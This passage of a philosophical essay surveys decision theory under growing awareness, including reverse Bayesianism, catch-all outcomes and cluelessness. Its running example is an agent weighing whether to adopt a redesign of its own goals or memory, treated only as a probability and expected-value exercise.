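The agent still needs a basis for the 0.2 and the 0.1, and acts are often not independent. Chakravarty and colleagues contrast two pairs of risks. Whether fracking contaminates groundwater is probably unrelated to whether importing liquefied gas causes a fire, but the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common HIV is.

A trial and a permanent adoption of the same redesign are dependent acts, as in the HIV case, because the point of a trial is to learn what adoption would do. The agent therefore also needs to know how strongly they are correlated. Suppose adopting leads to impairment with probability 0.2, and the agent then thinks of running a trial, which has the same probability of impairment. If the two were independent, the probability of impairment from both would be 0.04. If their correlation is 0.5, the formula Chakravarty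 and colleagues derive gives 0.04 + 0.5 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.12, three times as much. An agent facing a new kind of redesign is unlikely to know the correlation.

### Discoveries that are also evidence

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson argue that a discovery can give an agent a good reason to change the ratios themselves, and they offer three counterexamples.

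In the first example, nineteenth-century physicists had never considered special relativity, but they had views on whether a moving observer would measure a different speed for light. Once they accepted the theory Einstein proposed, their confidence that the measured speed would always be the same rose relative to their confidence that it would differ.

In the second, someone sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner had claimed to be working late. The person concludes that the partner and best friend are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something the person had not considered, that the two may be planning a surprise birthday party. This new possibility makes an affair less probable relative to the two being merely warm friends.

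The first two examples are expansions, while the third is a refinement. A film-goer knows that tonight's film is in French or German and that it is a thriller or a comedy. The film-goer then realizes that the language might be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and the film-goer associates easy language with thrillers. A thriller therefore becomes more probable relative to a comedy.

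An agent considering a redesign could easily be in the film-goer's position. It might think success is four times as probable as impairment, then realize that the redesign could alter the routine it uses to catch its own mistakes. This realization splits each of the old possibilities in two, according to whether the routine still works, but it also gives the agent a reason to raise the probability of impairment. If the agent kept the ratio at four to one, it would be ignoring that reason.

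Defenders of the rule might reply that the film-goer has only corrected sloppy reasoning, since the owner's character was already a reason to expect a simple film. Steele and Stefánsson answer that the film-goer could not have made that inference before thinking of language as one of the ways a film can be simple. Defenders might also reply that "the measured speed of light never varies" was a different proposition before Einstein, so no ratio between old propositions has changed. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply ad hoc. If applied generally, it would also make the rule useless, because no old propositions would remain after a discovery for the rule to apply to.

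A better defence divides the change into two steps. The agent first becomes aware of the new possibility and keeps its ratios, and then learns something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing prompts the second step, since no new evidence has arrived. That is not quite right in the party case, because the person can go back to the old evidence, the visit to the friend's house, and ask how well the new explanation fits it. But even if this saves the rule, the rule then covers only the probabilities the agent holds briefly between the two steps. The agent will act on the probabilities it has after the second step, which the rule does not determine.

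Steele and Stefánsson also test a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity. Let T* be the proposition that one of the old possibilities is the true one. The principle requires

P₊(A | T*) = P(A)

for every old proposition A, where P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P₊ its probability afterwards. When the film-goer realizes that the film might be a drama, T* is "thriller or comedy". In a refinement, however, the old possibilities still cover everything, so T* is certain and every old probability has to stay where it was. The film-goer who thinks of language difficulty breaks the principle for good reasons. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether it holds for expansion, and conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs a discovery affects from those it leaves alone. They keep the fixed ratios only for pairs of propositions on which the discovery has no bearing.

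### The other tenant and the other tails

The philosopher Richard Bradley extended reverse Bayesianism from states to all the propositions an agent has considered. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, presents two counterexamples to Bradley's version, one of which also applies to the restricted rule.

In the first case, a guest is staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord. The guest hears singing from the shower and gives probability 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, "the singer is a tenant" also has probability 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. Bradley's version requires "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" to stay equally probable, so the guest must give probability zero to the singer being another tenant, even after thinking of that possibility.

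Restricting the rule to mutually exclusive propositions does not help. "The landlord" and "a tenant" are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so both must stay at 0.5. "The landlord" and "Bob" are also mutually exclusive, so Bob must stay at 0.5 too, which again leaves no probability for the other tenant.

Steele and Stefánsson did not design their restricted rule for this mixture of refinement and expansion, but it gives a sensible answer. If the other tenant is singing, neither the landlord nor Bob is. The discovery therefore favours neither of them over the other, and the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. It does favour "a tenant" over "the landlord", so that ratio can change. The guest can take a little probability from the landlord and the same amount from Bob.

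In the second case, an onlooker watches the toss of a fair ten-pence coin. The onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion, and so gives heads, tails and the lion landing face up a probability of 0.5 each. The onlooker then learns that some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads and the lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so the restricted rule keeps them equal. If Stonehenge receives 0.2, heads and the lion fall to 0.4 each, and tails rises to 0.6. But learning about a second engraving is no reason to think that a fair coin favours tails, so the probability for Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion.

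| Case | Before the discovery | Sensible beliefs if the discovery receives 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The two cases have the same logical form and the same starting probabilities, so no rule that depends only on those can give the right answer in both.

These cases don't refute Karni and Vierø's theorems, because their model already specifies whether a discovery adds states or splits them. But the agent has to decide this when building the model, and the decision affects its probabilities. Suppose again that the agent gives success 0.8 and impairment 0.2, and then discovers indifference. If "success" was compatible with indifference, the discovery splits success, and impairment stays at 0.2. If "success" excluded indifference, and indifference receives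 0.2, impairment falls to 0.16.

Mahtani argues that people have attitudes even to possibilities that have never crossed their minds. A guest visiting what looks like a shared flat for the first time would be only mildly surprised to learn of another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. This difference must come from something already in their minds, such as a disposition to bet one way or another if someone raised the question. If so, what looks like a discovery may often be an old belief becoming conscious, and conditionalization can handle any evidence that prompted it.

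This is plausible for tenants and coins but less so for a radical redesign, because an agent may have no disposition to bet on an outcome it has no concepts for. Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts and transformative experiences as controversial cases and does not try to explain them.

Pettigrew adds a counterexample in which the discovery splits only one of several possibilities. Someone with no information about Jan assigns a probability of a third each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. They then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals, and assign a quarter to each of the four categories, as they would have if they had known of all four from the start. This raises the probability that Jan is a liberal from a third to a half.

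This example is less persuasive than Mahtani's because it relies on giving every category the same probability, however finely someone divides them. If the person then learned of five kinds of conservative, there would be eight categories, and the probability that Jan is a conservative would rise to 5/8. Pettigrew replies that political categories do not come in reliable levels, so we cannot infer anything about how many ordoliberals there are from the fact that "ordoliberal" is a subdivision. If so, we also have reason to distrust the first division into thirds.

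### Repairs

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to Mahtani by dividing awareness growth into two stages. In the first, awareness revision, the agent works out which new propositions correspond to which old ones. The agent assigns probabilities only in the second stage, belief extension, where a reformulated version of reverse Bayesianism applies. For example, the onlooker could first settle that tails is the old possibility to carry forward and that the lion is now just one way for tails to happen. Roussos shows that the reformulated rule can handle cases like Mahtani's. His model leaves the hardest part, choosing how to match the propositions, to the agent's judgement, though he recommends keeping earlier reasoning wherever the discovery has not affected it. He describes the proposal as partial.

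A more radical response denies that expansion ever happens. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson imagines someone with a wrapped book who thinks it may be a novel or a collection of poems and has never heard of short stories. On the usual description, learning about short stories adds a third possibility. On de Canson's refinement view, the person already had three possibilities: a novel, poems and something else. Learning about short stories splits "something else" into short stories and whatever still remains.

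De Canson argues that the laws of probability already require this. An agent with a probability for rain must also have one for no rain. Likewise, an agent with a probability for "a novel or poems" must have one for its negation, which is the catch-all. If all awareness growth is refinement, an agent does not need to ask whether an old proposition is still the same one after a discovery. She considers this a step towards stating reverse Bayesianism properly.

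Schipper gives an example that fits this view. Someone drawing balls from an urn assigns probability 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to a new colour, and then draws a green ball. The probabilities of red and blue can stay the same, while green and the colours still unseen share the remaining 1/4.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of "something else" when it has no idea what the full range of possibilities is. Even if it can, the refinement view doesn't remove their third counterexample, since the film-goer's discovery was already a refinement. The view also moves a difficulty instead of solving it, because an agent that no longer has to find a probability for short stories from scratch must already have found one for the catch-all.

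Other repairs extend the original model. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a new consequence to rule out states that the agent previously thought possible. An agent that learns how a redesign could cause indifference might also see that one of its old hopes was never realistic. The hope's probability then drops to zero, so the ratio between it and the probability of any surviving possibility cannot stay fixed. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid let a discovery leave the agent facing ambiguity, and Schipper lists Piermont's *Unforeseen Evidence* (2021) as another generalization of the rule. These models describe more kinds of discovery than the original did, but they constrain the agent less.

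### Whether the arguments for conditionalization carry over

Some of the strong arguments for conditionalization might also support reverse Bayesianism. Pettigrew applies six of these arguments to awareness growth and finds that they lead to three different conclusions, which he calls Anything Goes, the Weak Reflection Principle and Conservatism.

In 1976, Peter Brown compared plans that specify in advance which beliefs to adopt in response to each piece of evidence that might arrive. He proved that planning to conditionalize gives the highest expected utility, by the agent's present beliefs, whatever choices the agent will face later. An agent can't consciously plan for discovering a new possibility, since thinking of the possibility is already discovering it. Pettigrew suggests that a plan might instead be a disposition to respond in a certain way, which an agent can have without having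 thought of the possibility. A programmer could build such a disposition into an artificial agent.

A second obstacle is harder to overcome. An agent can calculate a plan's expected utility only if it knows what it would learn in each state. Its old states do not specify which discoveries it will make, so it cannot do the calculation. The argument therefore places no constraint on its new beliefs, which is the view called Anything Goes.

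Someone could try to rescue the argument by adding probabilities for the possible discoveries while leaving the agent's existing probabilities alone. The result is Conservatism, which requires the agent to keep every old probability unchanged. An agent that had given success 0.8 and impairment 0.2 would then have to give indifference probability 0. Pettigrew rejects the rescue as question-begging because it assumes that the new probabilities should be judged from the standpoint of the old ones.

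A version of David Lewis's argument does better. It shows that an agent's present probabilities must be a weighted average of those it might adopt later, because otherwise it will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. This requirement, the Weak Reflection Principle, applies to discoveries as well as to evidence, but it permits strange plans. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to Jan being on the political left and 1/2 to the right. If they discover that the left divides into socialists and communists, they plan to lower the probability of the left to 5/12. If they discover that the right divides into social and fiscal conservatives, they plan to lower the probability of the right to 5/12, which raises the left to 7/12. They have no reason for either change, but the plan satisfies the principle because 5/12 and 7/12 average to 1/2.

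So none of these arguments singles out reverse Bayesianism, and Pettigrew concludes that rationality constrains responses to discoveries much less than responses to evidence. This removes one source of support for the rule but does not show that the rule is bad. When a discovery has no bearing on the old possibilities, an agent that keeps the ratios between their probabilities at least avoids changing its mind without a reason.

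### Doubt about the old probabilities

Schipper raises a different worry in his note of October 2025. An agent formed its old probability ratios using a list of possibilities that turned out to be incomplete, so it is not obvious why it should keep trusting them. He shows that even slight doubt about these ratios can lead the agent to violate reverse Bayesianism.

In his example, the agent is unsure which of two sets of probabilities to use for a proposition p and its negation. It is 90 per cent confident in the first set, which gives each a probability of 1/2, and 10 per cent confident in the second, which gives p 2/3 and its negation 1/3. It acts on the set it is more confident in, so it treats p and its negation as equally probable.

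The agent then becomes aware of another proposition, q, which splits each possibility in two. Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how to divide the probability between the halves, so a single old set can have many permissible successors. Suppose the agent considers ten successors of the first set and spreads its 90 per cent confidence evenly over them, giving each 9 per cent. It considers only one successor of the second set:

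- p and q: 3/6
- p without q: 1/6
- q without p: 1/6
- neither: 1/6

This one successor keeps the full 10 per cent, so the agent now trusts it more than any other and acts on it. (Schipper prints different figures for this successor, which make p three times as probable as its negation. The figures here come from an earlier example in his note and keep the intended ratio of two to one. The result is the same with either.) The agent used to treat p and its negation as equally probable and now treats p as twice as probable, although it applied reverse Bayesianism to each set of probabilities and to its confidence in them. The same thing can happen even if the agent starts with 99 per cent confidence in the first set, but it would need to consider a hundred successors instead of ten.

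The result depends on the agent acting on a single set and ignoring the rest. If it averaged all the sets, weighted by its confidence in each, the probability of p would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.517, both before and after the discovery, and the ratio would stay the same. Schipper acknowledges that picking the most trusted set is not purely Bayesian. He borrows the procedure from Pietro Ortoleva's model of how people react to unexpected news. It resembles what scientists do when they work within one theory until another looks better.

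Schipper suggests that reverse Bayesianism is more plausible for discoveries that are not transformative in L. A. Paul's sense. Drawing a green ball from an urn gives no reason to rethink the odds of red against blue, but becoming a parent might make someone reconsider most of what they believed about their future. He presents his procedure as a possible way to extend the rule to transformative discoveries, since it lets the agent drop its old probabilities and adopt a successor of some other set of probabilities. He still expects the original rule to be widely useful in economics, where it helps theorists work out how contracts should change when people become aware of more possibilities.

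The experimental evidence so far also concerns ordinary discoveries. Chakravarty and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and colleagues whose results are consistent with reverse Bayesianism. In 2017 Ma and Schipper tested whether people's risk preferences stay the same when they become aware of more, and could not reject the assumption that they do. Araujo and Piermont also tested this assumption in *Unawareness and risk taking* (2023). Failing to reject an assumption is weak support for it, and Schipper points out that participants in the 2017 experiment learned only of additional outcomes in some lotteries. The experiment was unlikely to change what they cared about, but redesigning an agent's goals might change what the agent cares about. The agent could then rank even familiar lotteries differently, contrary to Karni and Vierø's axioms.

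### Deciding whether to risk a discovery

An agent can apply reverse Bayesianism only after it has made a discovery. When deciding whether to adopt a redesign, it may suspect there is something it has not thought of, but it has no new possibility to put into the formula. It can foresee that success will still be four times as probable as impairment after a discovery that has no bearing on either, but this holds whether the discovery is a minor nuisance or a disaster.

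In a talk based on joint work with Steele, Stefansson argued that rationality hardly constrains how people respond to an actual discovery, but places surprisingly strict limits on how they can expect to respond to one they anticipate. One such limit, Awareness Reflection, ties an agent's present attitudes to those it expects to have once it is more aware. To use it in deciding whether to adopt the redesign, the agent needs some estimate of how likely a discovery is and how good or bad it would be. Karni and Vierø's original model includes neither estimate, though in their 2017 model the agent anticipates becoming more aware.

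## Giving a probability and a value to what has not been conceived

In *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014, final version 2017), Karni and Vierø model an agent that assigns both a probability and a value to outcomes it has not thought of. In their earlier theory of reverse Bayesianism, an agent always acts as if its list of consequences were complete, however often it has had to add to the list. In the newer model, the agent has learned from those additions and expects to make more.

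### A consequence called "none of the above"

The agent again starts with the acts and consequences it knows. Karni and Vierø add one more consequence, x, which means "none of the above". The agent does not know whether x stands for one unknown consequence, many or none. With two acts and two known consequences, adding x raises the number of states from 2² = 4 to 3² = 9.

In a November 2014 draft, Karni and Vierø give the example of a voyage from Spain to India, either by the familiar route around the Cape of Good Hope or by an untried route west. The traveller knows of two possible consequences, arriving safely and sinking.

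| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ | s₅ | s₆ | s₇ | s₈ | s₉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar route | arrive | sink | arrive | sink | x | x | arrive | sink | x |
| Untried route | arrive | arrive | sink | sink | arrive | sink | x | x | x |

The traveller can fully describe the first four states. In the other five, at least one route leads to something the traveller cannot describe. If the traveller then learns of a third consequence, such as reaching a new continent, the first four states stay the same and the other five split into twelve, for a total of 4² = 16. Some of these states still include "none of the above".

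Karni and Vierø measure how much an agent values something it cannot describe by using bets that yield x only in states where something new turns up. A promise to hand over "whatever new consequence we discover" would be meaningless in s₁ because nobody could ever settle it there, although somebody could in s₅ to s₉.

Suppose that success has utility 10 and impairment −10, and that the agent is indifferent between getting something new, x, and taking a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of success and a 70 per cent chance of impairment. Its utility for x is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4. The utility of x can also fall outside the range for known outcomes, so the model can represent an agent that fears something worse than anything it can name. For example, if the agent is indifferent between certain impairment and an even chance of success or x, its utility for x must be −30, since 0.5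 × 10 + 0.5 × (−30) = −10.

Karni and Vierø add one axiom to the usual ones. It requires the agent's attitude to x to be the same whatever a bet pays in the fully describable states. They prove that an agent whose preferences meet all these axioms ranks acts by the following formula.

EU(a) = Σ P(a leads to c) · u(c) + P(a leads to x) · u(x)

The sum runs over the known consequences c. If the agent gives x probability zero, this is ordinary expected utility.

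Karni and Vierø interpret u(x) as the agent's feeling about the unknown, which may be fear, excitement or indifference. Steele and Stefánsson object to treating u(x) only as a matter of temperament. They accept that a taste for surprise matters to someone who goes to an arts festival hoping to find a new genre. But they think an agent can also base the value of the unknown on evidence, as it does for anything else it can describe only roughly. The theorem is compatible with both interpretations. A timid agent and an agent with good evidence of danger might both have a u(x) of −30, and we could not tell them apart by their choices alone.

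### The familiar route and the untried one

The traveller is sure from past experience that the familiar route can only end in arrival or sinking, so s₅, s₆ and s₉ have probability zero. Writing π₁ for the probability of s₁ and so on, the two routes have these expected utilities:

EU(familiar) = u(arrive) · (π₁ + π₃ + π₇) + u(sink) · (π₂ + π₄ + π₈)

EU(untried) = u(arrive) · (π₁ + π₂) + u(sink) · (π₃ + π₄) + u(x) · (π₇ + π₈)

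Karni and Vierø show that the traveller will prefer the familiar route if the traveller values the unknown less than a safe arrival and π₃ is at least as large as π₂ + π₈. In s₃ the familiar route is safe and the untried one sinks the ship. In s₂ and s₈ the familiar route sinks the ship and the untried one has a different outcome.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.5 for s₁, 0.05 for s₂, 0.15 for s₃, 0.05 for s₄, 0.2 for s₇ and 0.05 for s₈. On the familiar route, the traveller reaches India with probability 0.85 and sinks with probability 0.15. On the untried route, the traveller reaches India with probability 0.55, sinks with probability 0.2 and meets an unknown outcome x with probability 0.25. If reaching India is worth 10 and sinking −10, the familiar route has an expected utility of 7 and the untried one has 3.5 + 0.25 · u(x). The traveller should sail west only if u(x) is above 14, which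 means expecting the unknown outcome to be better than reaching India.

In the final version of the paper, Karni and Vierø replace the routes with two medicines. One has been in use for years, while the other has done better in tests but might have side effects that nobody has seen. A patient might bet that the new medicine is more likely to work and still take the old one. This would be inconsistent if the patient thought that success and failure were the only possible outcomes, because taking a medicine would then be equivalent to betting on it. Together, these choices show that the patient suspects there are other outcomes and thinks the new medicine is more likely to lead to them.

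### Ignorance that grows or shrinks

A discovery can change how much an agent thinks is left to discover. Karni and Vierø contrast geographical exploration, in which each region found left fewer to find, with the discovery of the structure of DNA, which settled some questions and raised many more. In their model, the agent keeps the probability ratios among the states it could already describe, as reverse Bayesianism requires, and also keeps the ratios among the states it could not fully describe. But the total probability of "none of the above" can rise, fall or stay the same.

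Suppose an agent gives probability 0.8 to the states it can describe and 0.2 to the rest. It then discovers that a redesign could make it lose interest in its projects, and it gives the newly describable states 0.1.

| Reaction to the discovery | Old describable states | Newly describable states | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less remains to be found | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| As much remains as before | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
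| More remains than it thought | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

All three reactions are consistent with the axioms. The theory therefore permits an agent that changes itself in small steps to respond to its first surprise either by taking the next step more confidently or by stopping. Karni and Vierø add that an agent whose sense of ignorance never shrinks must think there will always be more consequences to find.

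*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the model to many periods. An agent that expects to make discoveries cannot be sure it will still want to follow a complete plan it makes now, because the discoveries may change its preferences. So it plans using its current best estimate of its later utilities and treats everything undiscovered as a single consequence. After a discovery it may change its plan, but it still regards the old one as right given what it was aware of at the time.

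### Declining an option that looks best on every named outcome

Steele and Stefánsson use a column headed "??" for much the same purpose as x. The column represents a broad class of possibilities that the agent suspects it may later be able to describe. They call it a subjective catch-all because it does not have to cover everything the agent is unaware of.

Their main example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect, but nobody has tried geoengineering on the scale needed to counter climate change, and most of its side effects are unknown. A policymaker might think geoengineering is the better option in every outcome they can name and still decide against it.

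Suppose the policymaker gives the named outcomes a total probability of 0.9 and expects geoengineering to be 5 units better than doing without it if one of them happens. The catch-all has probability 0.1, and the policymaker expects geoengineering to be 60 units worse in that case. The overall difference is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5, so the policymaker rejects geoengineering. This is ordinary expected utility maximization, with no special rule of caution. The 60 is a difference between the two options, because doing without geoengineering could also have consequences nobody has thought of. An agent that keeps its present design should likewise allow for unknown ways that design could fail.

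An observer can also use the policymaker's choice to infer how they value the catch-all. If the policymaker gives the catch-all probability 0.1 and declines geoengineering, they must expect geoengineering to be at least 45 worse in the catch-all, since 0.9 × 5 = 0.1 × 45. This method works only if the policymaker regards some outcomes as fully described, so that the observer can separate the policymaker's attitude to those outcomes from their attitude to the rest.

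The method still works if only some outcomes are incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson split the outcome "geoengineering causes severe smog" into "severe smog, and otherwise things stay as they are" and "severe smog, and something else changes too". The second part is a catch-all inside a known outcome. An observer can work out how the policymaker feels about this unknown part by comparing the policymaker's preferences given each part with their preferences given severe smog in general.

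But the policymaker may suspect that every outcome has some further feature they cannot describe. The method then fails because it has no fully described outcome to use for comparison. The policymaker can still prefer one option to the other, but nobody can tell from their preferences how much weight they give the unknown feature. A radical redesign could easily create this problem. If it changed the agent's motives in a way the agent has no concept of, the change could affect both success and impairment, and "success" would no longer be a reliable point of comparison.

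*A representation result for choice under conscious unawareness* (Walker and Dietz 2011) gives a model that suits this case better. In this model, a state can leave an act's payoff open. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible payoffs in each state without knowing what would cause them. It may treat this uncertainty more cautiously than that of a roulette wheel, whose possible results it understands completely. Walker and Dietz call this extra caution ignorance aversion.

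They compare two ways of reducing carbon dioxide: replacing fossil-fuel power plants with wind farms, and pouring iron into the ocean to feed plankton that absorb the gas. Suppose the wind farms are certain to bring a benefit of 100, while the iron is equally likely to bring 0 or 200 for reasons the agent cannot identify. The agent might value a roulette bet with those payoffs at 100, the average, but if it is ignorance-averse, it would value the iron at less. For instance, if it averages the square roots of the iron's payoffs and squares the result, it gets 50.

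Ignorance aversion is a different reason for caution from a low u(x). An ignorance-averse agent dislikes relying on something it understands poorly, even when it does not expect the surprises to be bad on average. Walker and Dietz acknowledge that such an agent can violate the standard axioms of expected utility, but think the violation can be reasonable. A critic would say that the agent should express all its caution through its estimates of what might happen.

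### Learning from past surprises

Grant and Quiggin argue that an agent that has often become aware of new possibilities should infer that there are more to come. They developed this argument for games in which the players can see only part of what might happen. According to Vierø, these players can also have inductive grounds for thinking that particular moves will lead to surprises, so the inference can count against some acts more than others. These grounds for expecting surprises do not by themselves tell the agent how probable the surprises are.

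Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, gets a probability by borrowing from statisticians and geneticists, who have long tried to predict whether the next animal in a sample will belong to a new species. A naturalist cannot list unknown species, but can consider patterns, such as the second animal being of the same species as the first and the third being of a different one. Suppose someone has sampled T objects and found k different kinds. Then

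P(the next object is of a new kind) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

and a kind that has already turned up n times has probability (n − α) / (T + θ) of turning up next. The number θ reflects how strongly the person expected novelty at the start. The number α, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how much each new kind raises their expectation of another.

Schipper describes this as a mental urn that starts with one black ball of weight θ. Drawing the black ball means finding something new. The person then puts it back, adds α to the black weight, and adds a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − α. After drawing a coloured ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. If α is zero, the chance of novelty depends only on how long the person has been sampling. If θ is also 1, that chance is 1/(T + 1), a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

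Suppose an agent has modified itself twenty times and has seen five kinds of side effect, each of which surprised it the first time. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the chance that the next modification will produce a new kind is (2.5 + 1)/21, or about 0.17. If it had seen fifteen kinds, the chance would be about 0.40. With α = 0, it would be about 0.05 in both cases.

The agent therefore still has to choose α and θ. Schipper shows how an observer could infer them from the agent's bets, but that only reveals what the agent already expects. The formula also assumes that each draw happens in the same way, so that the order of the results carries no information. This assumption may fail if the agent has updated its memory twenty times and then redesigns its goals, because the redesign may be a different kind of draw. Even where the formula applies, it gives only the chance of something new, not whether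 it will be good or bad.

Steele and Stefánsson also use experience to estimate the value of what has not been conceived. Their policymaker may expect the unknown effects of geoengineering to be bad because the unforeseen effects of earlier major technologies often harmed nature and society. This evidence depends on which effects people noticed.

### A separate chance of surprise for each act

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent that is unsure how its actions cause their effects. The agent considers several causal models, meaning sets of equations that link one variable to another, and gives each a probability. It also recognizes that all of them may be wrong. It therefore gives each act a its own chance of surprise, ξ(a), and gives a single value v* to learning something that would make it abandon its present beliefs. The value of an act is

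Val*(a) = ξ(a) · v* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (expected value of a under the models the agent has)

The second part includes the value of what the agent might learn and use later. The agent also revises the probability it assigns to surprise as it observes the results of its acts.

Halpern and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about a governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect it, some of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more cobras than before. The governor's causal model did not include breeding. In the formal version of the story, he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5.

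Suppose the governor had suspected a gap, set v* at −5 and considered only the immediate result. If doing nothing carried no chance of surprise, the bounty would have been worth −5ξ − (1 − ξ) = −1 − 4ξ, against −2 for doing nothing. He should then have offered the bounty only if he thought the chance of surprise was below one in four. He could have reached this conclusion without thinking of cobra breeding, as long as he had some idea of how often schemes like his go wrong.

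An agent that avoids every act with a high chance of surprise may never find out whether its fears were justified. Halpern and colleagues describe an imaginary tribe that prays every morning because it believes the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises after every prayer, so the tribe never sees any evidence against its belief. An agent that turns down every redesign because it expects bad surprises might likewise never see evidence against that expectation.

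### Different unknowns for different acts

In the formula in *Unintended Consequences*, the chance of surprise can differ between acts, but every surprise has the same value. Vierø (2022), in *Lost in objective translation*, lets the value vary too. She gives the example of someone who expects good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones from artificial intelligence in warfare. One good surprise came when researchers testing sildenafil as a treatment for angina, a chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, noticed the side effect that led to the drug's sale as Viagra.

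In Vierø's model, an agent may have several unknowns in mind, such as "something terrible" and "a minor inconvenience". An outside observer can check whether something new happened, but not which of these the agent had expected. So the observer still uses a single x but lets its utility depend on the act and the state.

An observer who ignores this can mistake a consistent person for an irrational one. Vierø imagines two vaccines with identical scientific descriptions. A person expects a good surprise from the first and a bad one from the second, and so prefers the first vaccine to no vaccine and no vaccine to the second. An observer who records both as "vaccine" will conclude that the person prefers a vaccine to no vaccine and also no vaccine to a vaccine.

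This flexibility suits the redesign, since an agent may have good reason to fear unknown effects on its goals more than unknown effects on its memory. But it also makes the theory a weaker guide, because an agent can justify almost any choice between two untried acts by adjusting each act's utility for the unknown, without violating the axioms. Vierø also notes that the agent's expectations may be wrong, and that something it expected to be terrible may turn out to be a minor inconvenience.

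### Whether the value is arbitrary

Suppose a redesign has an expected utility of 6 on the outcomes the agent can name, keeping the present design has utility 0, and the catch-all has probability 0.2. The redesign is worth 0.8 × 6 + 0.2v, where v is the value of the catch-all. The agent should go ahead if v is −10, which makes the redesign worth 2.8, but not if v is −50, which makes it worth −5.2. An agent with no evidence about the unknown outcomes seems to have no reason to choose one value over the other, and so no reason to think the redesign is good rather than bad.

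In a 2021 talk, Joe Roussos raised this problem for longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should strongly influence what people do now. People already struggle to weigh the long-run effects they can think of, and Roussos argued that they are probably unaware of the most important ones.

Anthony DiGiovanni developed the argument in a series of essays in 2025, aimed at people who want to do the most good impartially, counting everyone's interests wherever and whenever they live. Whether one strategy has better expected consequences than another depends on which reasonable way these people use to assign precise values to what they are unaware of, and any choice between these ways is arbitrary. DiGiovanni concludes that they may have no grounds for thinking that any strategy, including doing nothing, is better than another. More research would not necessarily help, because any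 finite mind has to describe the future in coarse terms that leave out important differences.

The third essay, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives a procedure for comparing strategies. The chooser takes all the hypotheses they are aware of, adds a catch-all, and considers a range of precise values for them. One strategy is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the range. If v could be anything from −50 to 10, the redesign in the example is worth anything from −5.2 to 6.8, so it is neither better nor worse than keeping the present design. The two are not equally good either. If they were, raising the value of the redesign by 1 would make it better, but the range would only move to between −4.2 and 7.8, and the redesign would still be neither better nor worse.

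The procedure can still rank some options. If a second redesign has the same unknown outcomes as the first but does slightly better on the known ones, it is better on every assignment, even though the two ranges overlap. DiGiovanni concedes that the values in the range are arbitrary and defends the procedure only as the least bad way to represent a vague state of mind. This arbitrariness is a weakness, because an agent that starts with a slightly narrower range may get a definite answer.

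DiGiovanni rejects the argument that an agent can ignore unknown effects because, knowing nothing about them, it should expect them to be equally good or bad whatever it does. The argument also fails for the redesign. The agent has good reason to think that an untried design is more likely to surprise it than its present one, so the catch-alls for the two designs, which cover the outcomes it has not conceived, have different probabilities. Even if the agent knew nothing about two quantities, that would not be evidence that they are equal.

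Steele and Stefánsson's work suggests a better reply, that the catch-all is less unusual than it seems. Someone deciding whether to cycle or drive to work may consider "some unusual road incident" without listing every kind, from a collision to a swooping magpie. They can still judge that such incidents are worse for cyclists. If describing an outcome vaguely made its value arbitrary, most everyday decisions would be arbitrary too.

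The reply works for cyclists because they have made many trips and heard about many others. DiGiovanni accepts that intuition may be a good guide in familiar, local decisions like theirs, but thinks that an action's overall value for everyone, for all time, is unusually sensitive to factors nobody has thought of. An agent considering a redesign may fall between these two cases. It can check how similar changes affected its projects if it cares mainly about a few of them over the next year, but it has little to check against if it cares about the distant future or if nothing like the redesign has ever happened.

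*Cluelessness*, a summary of the debate, proposes testing some of these methods by studying how well they perform in fields where people have discovered important new considerations at different rates. A method that did well even where such discoveries were common would deserve more trust elsewhere. The summary also gives a more modest reason to admit ignorance. People who admit that they are following a plan only because nobody has offered a better one may act the same as people who are sure of it, but they will be more open to a better plan when one appears.

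An agent can check whether the arbitrariness matters before it settles on a value. If the catch-all has probability p, the redesign in the example is worth adopting only if v is above −6(1 − p)/p. When p is 0.2, the threshold is −24, which lies inside the range from −50 to 10, so the choice depends on a number the agent cannot justify. When p is 0.01, the threshold is −594, so the agent can adopt the redesign wherever in that range the true value lies. A minor change like hundreds the agent has already made might pass this test, but a radical redesign probably would not, because the agent has no record that would justify such a low p or rule out values far below −50.

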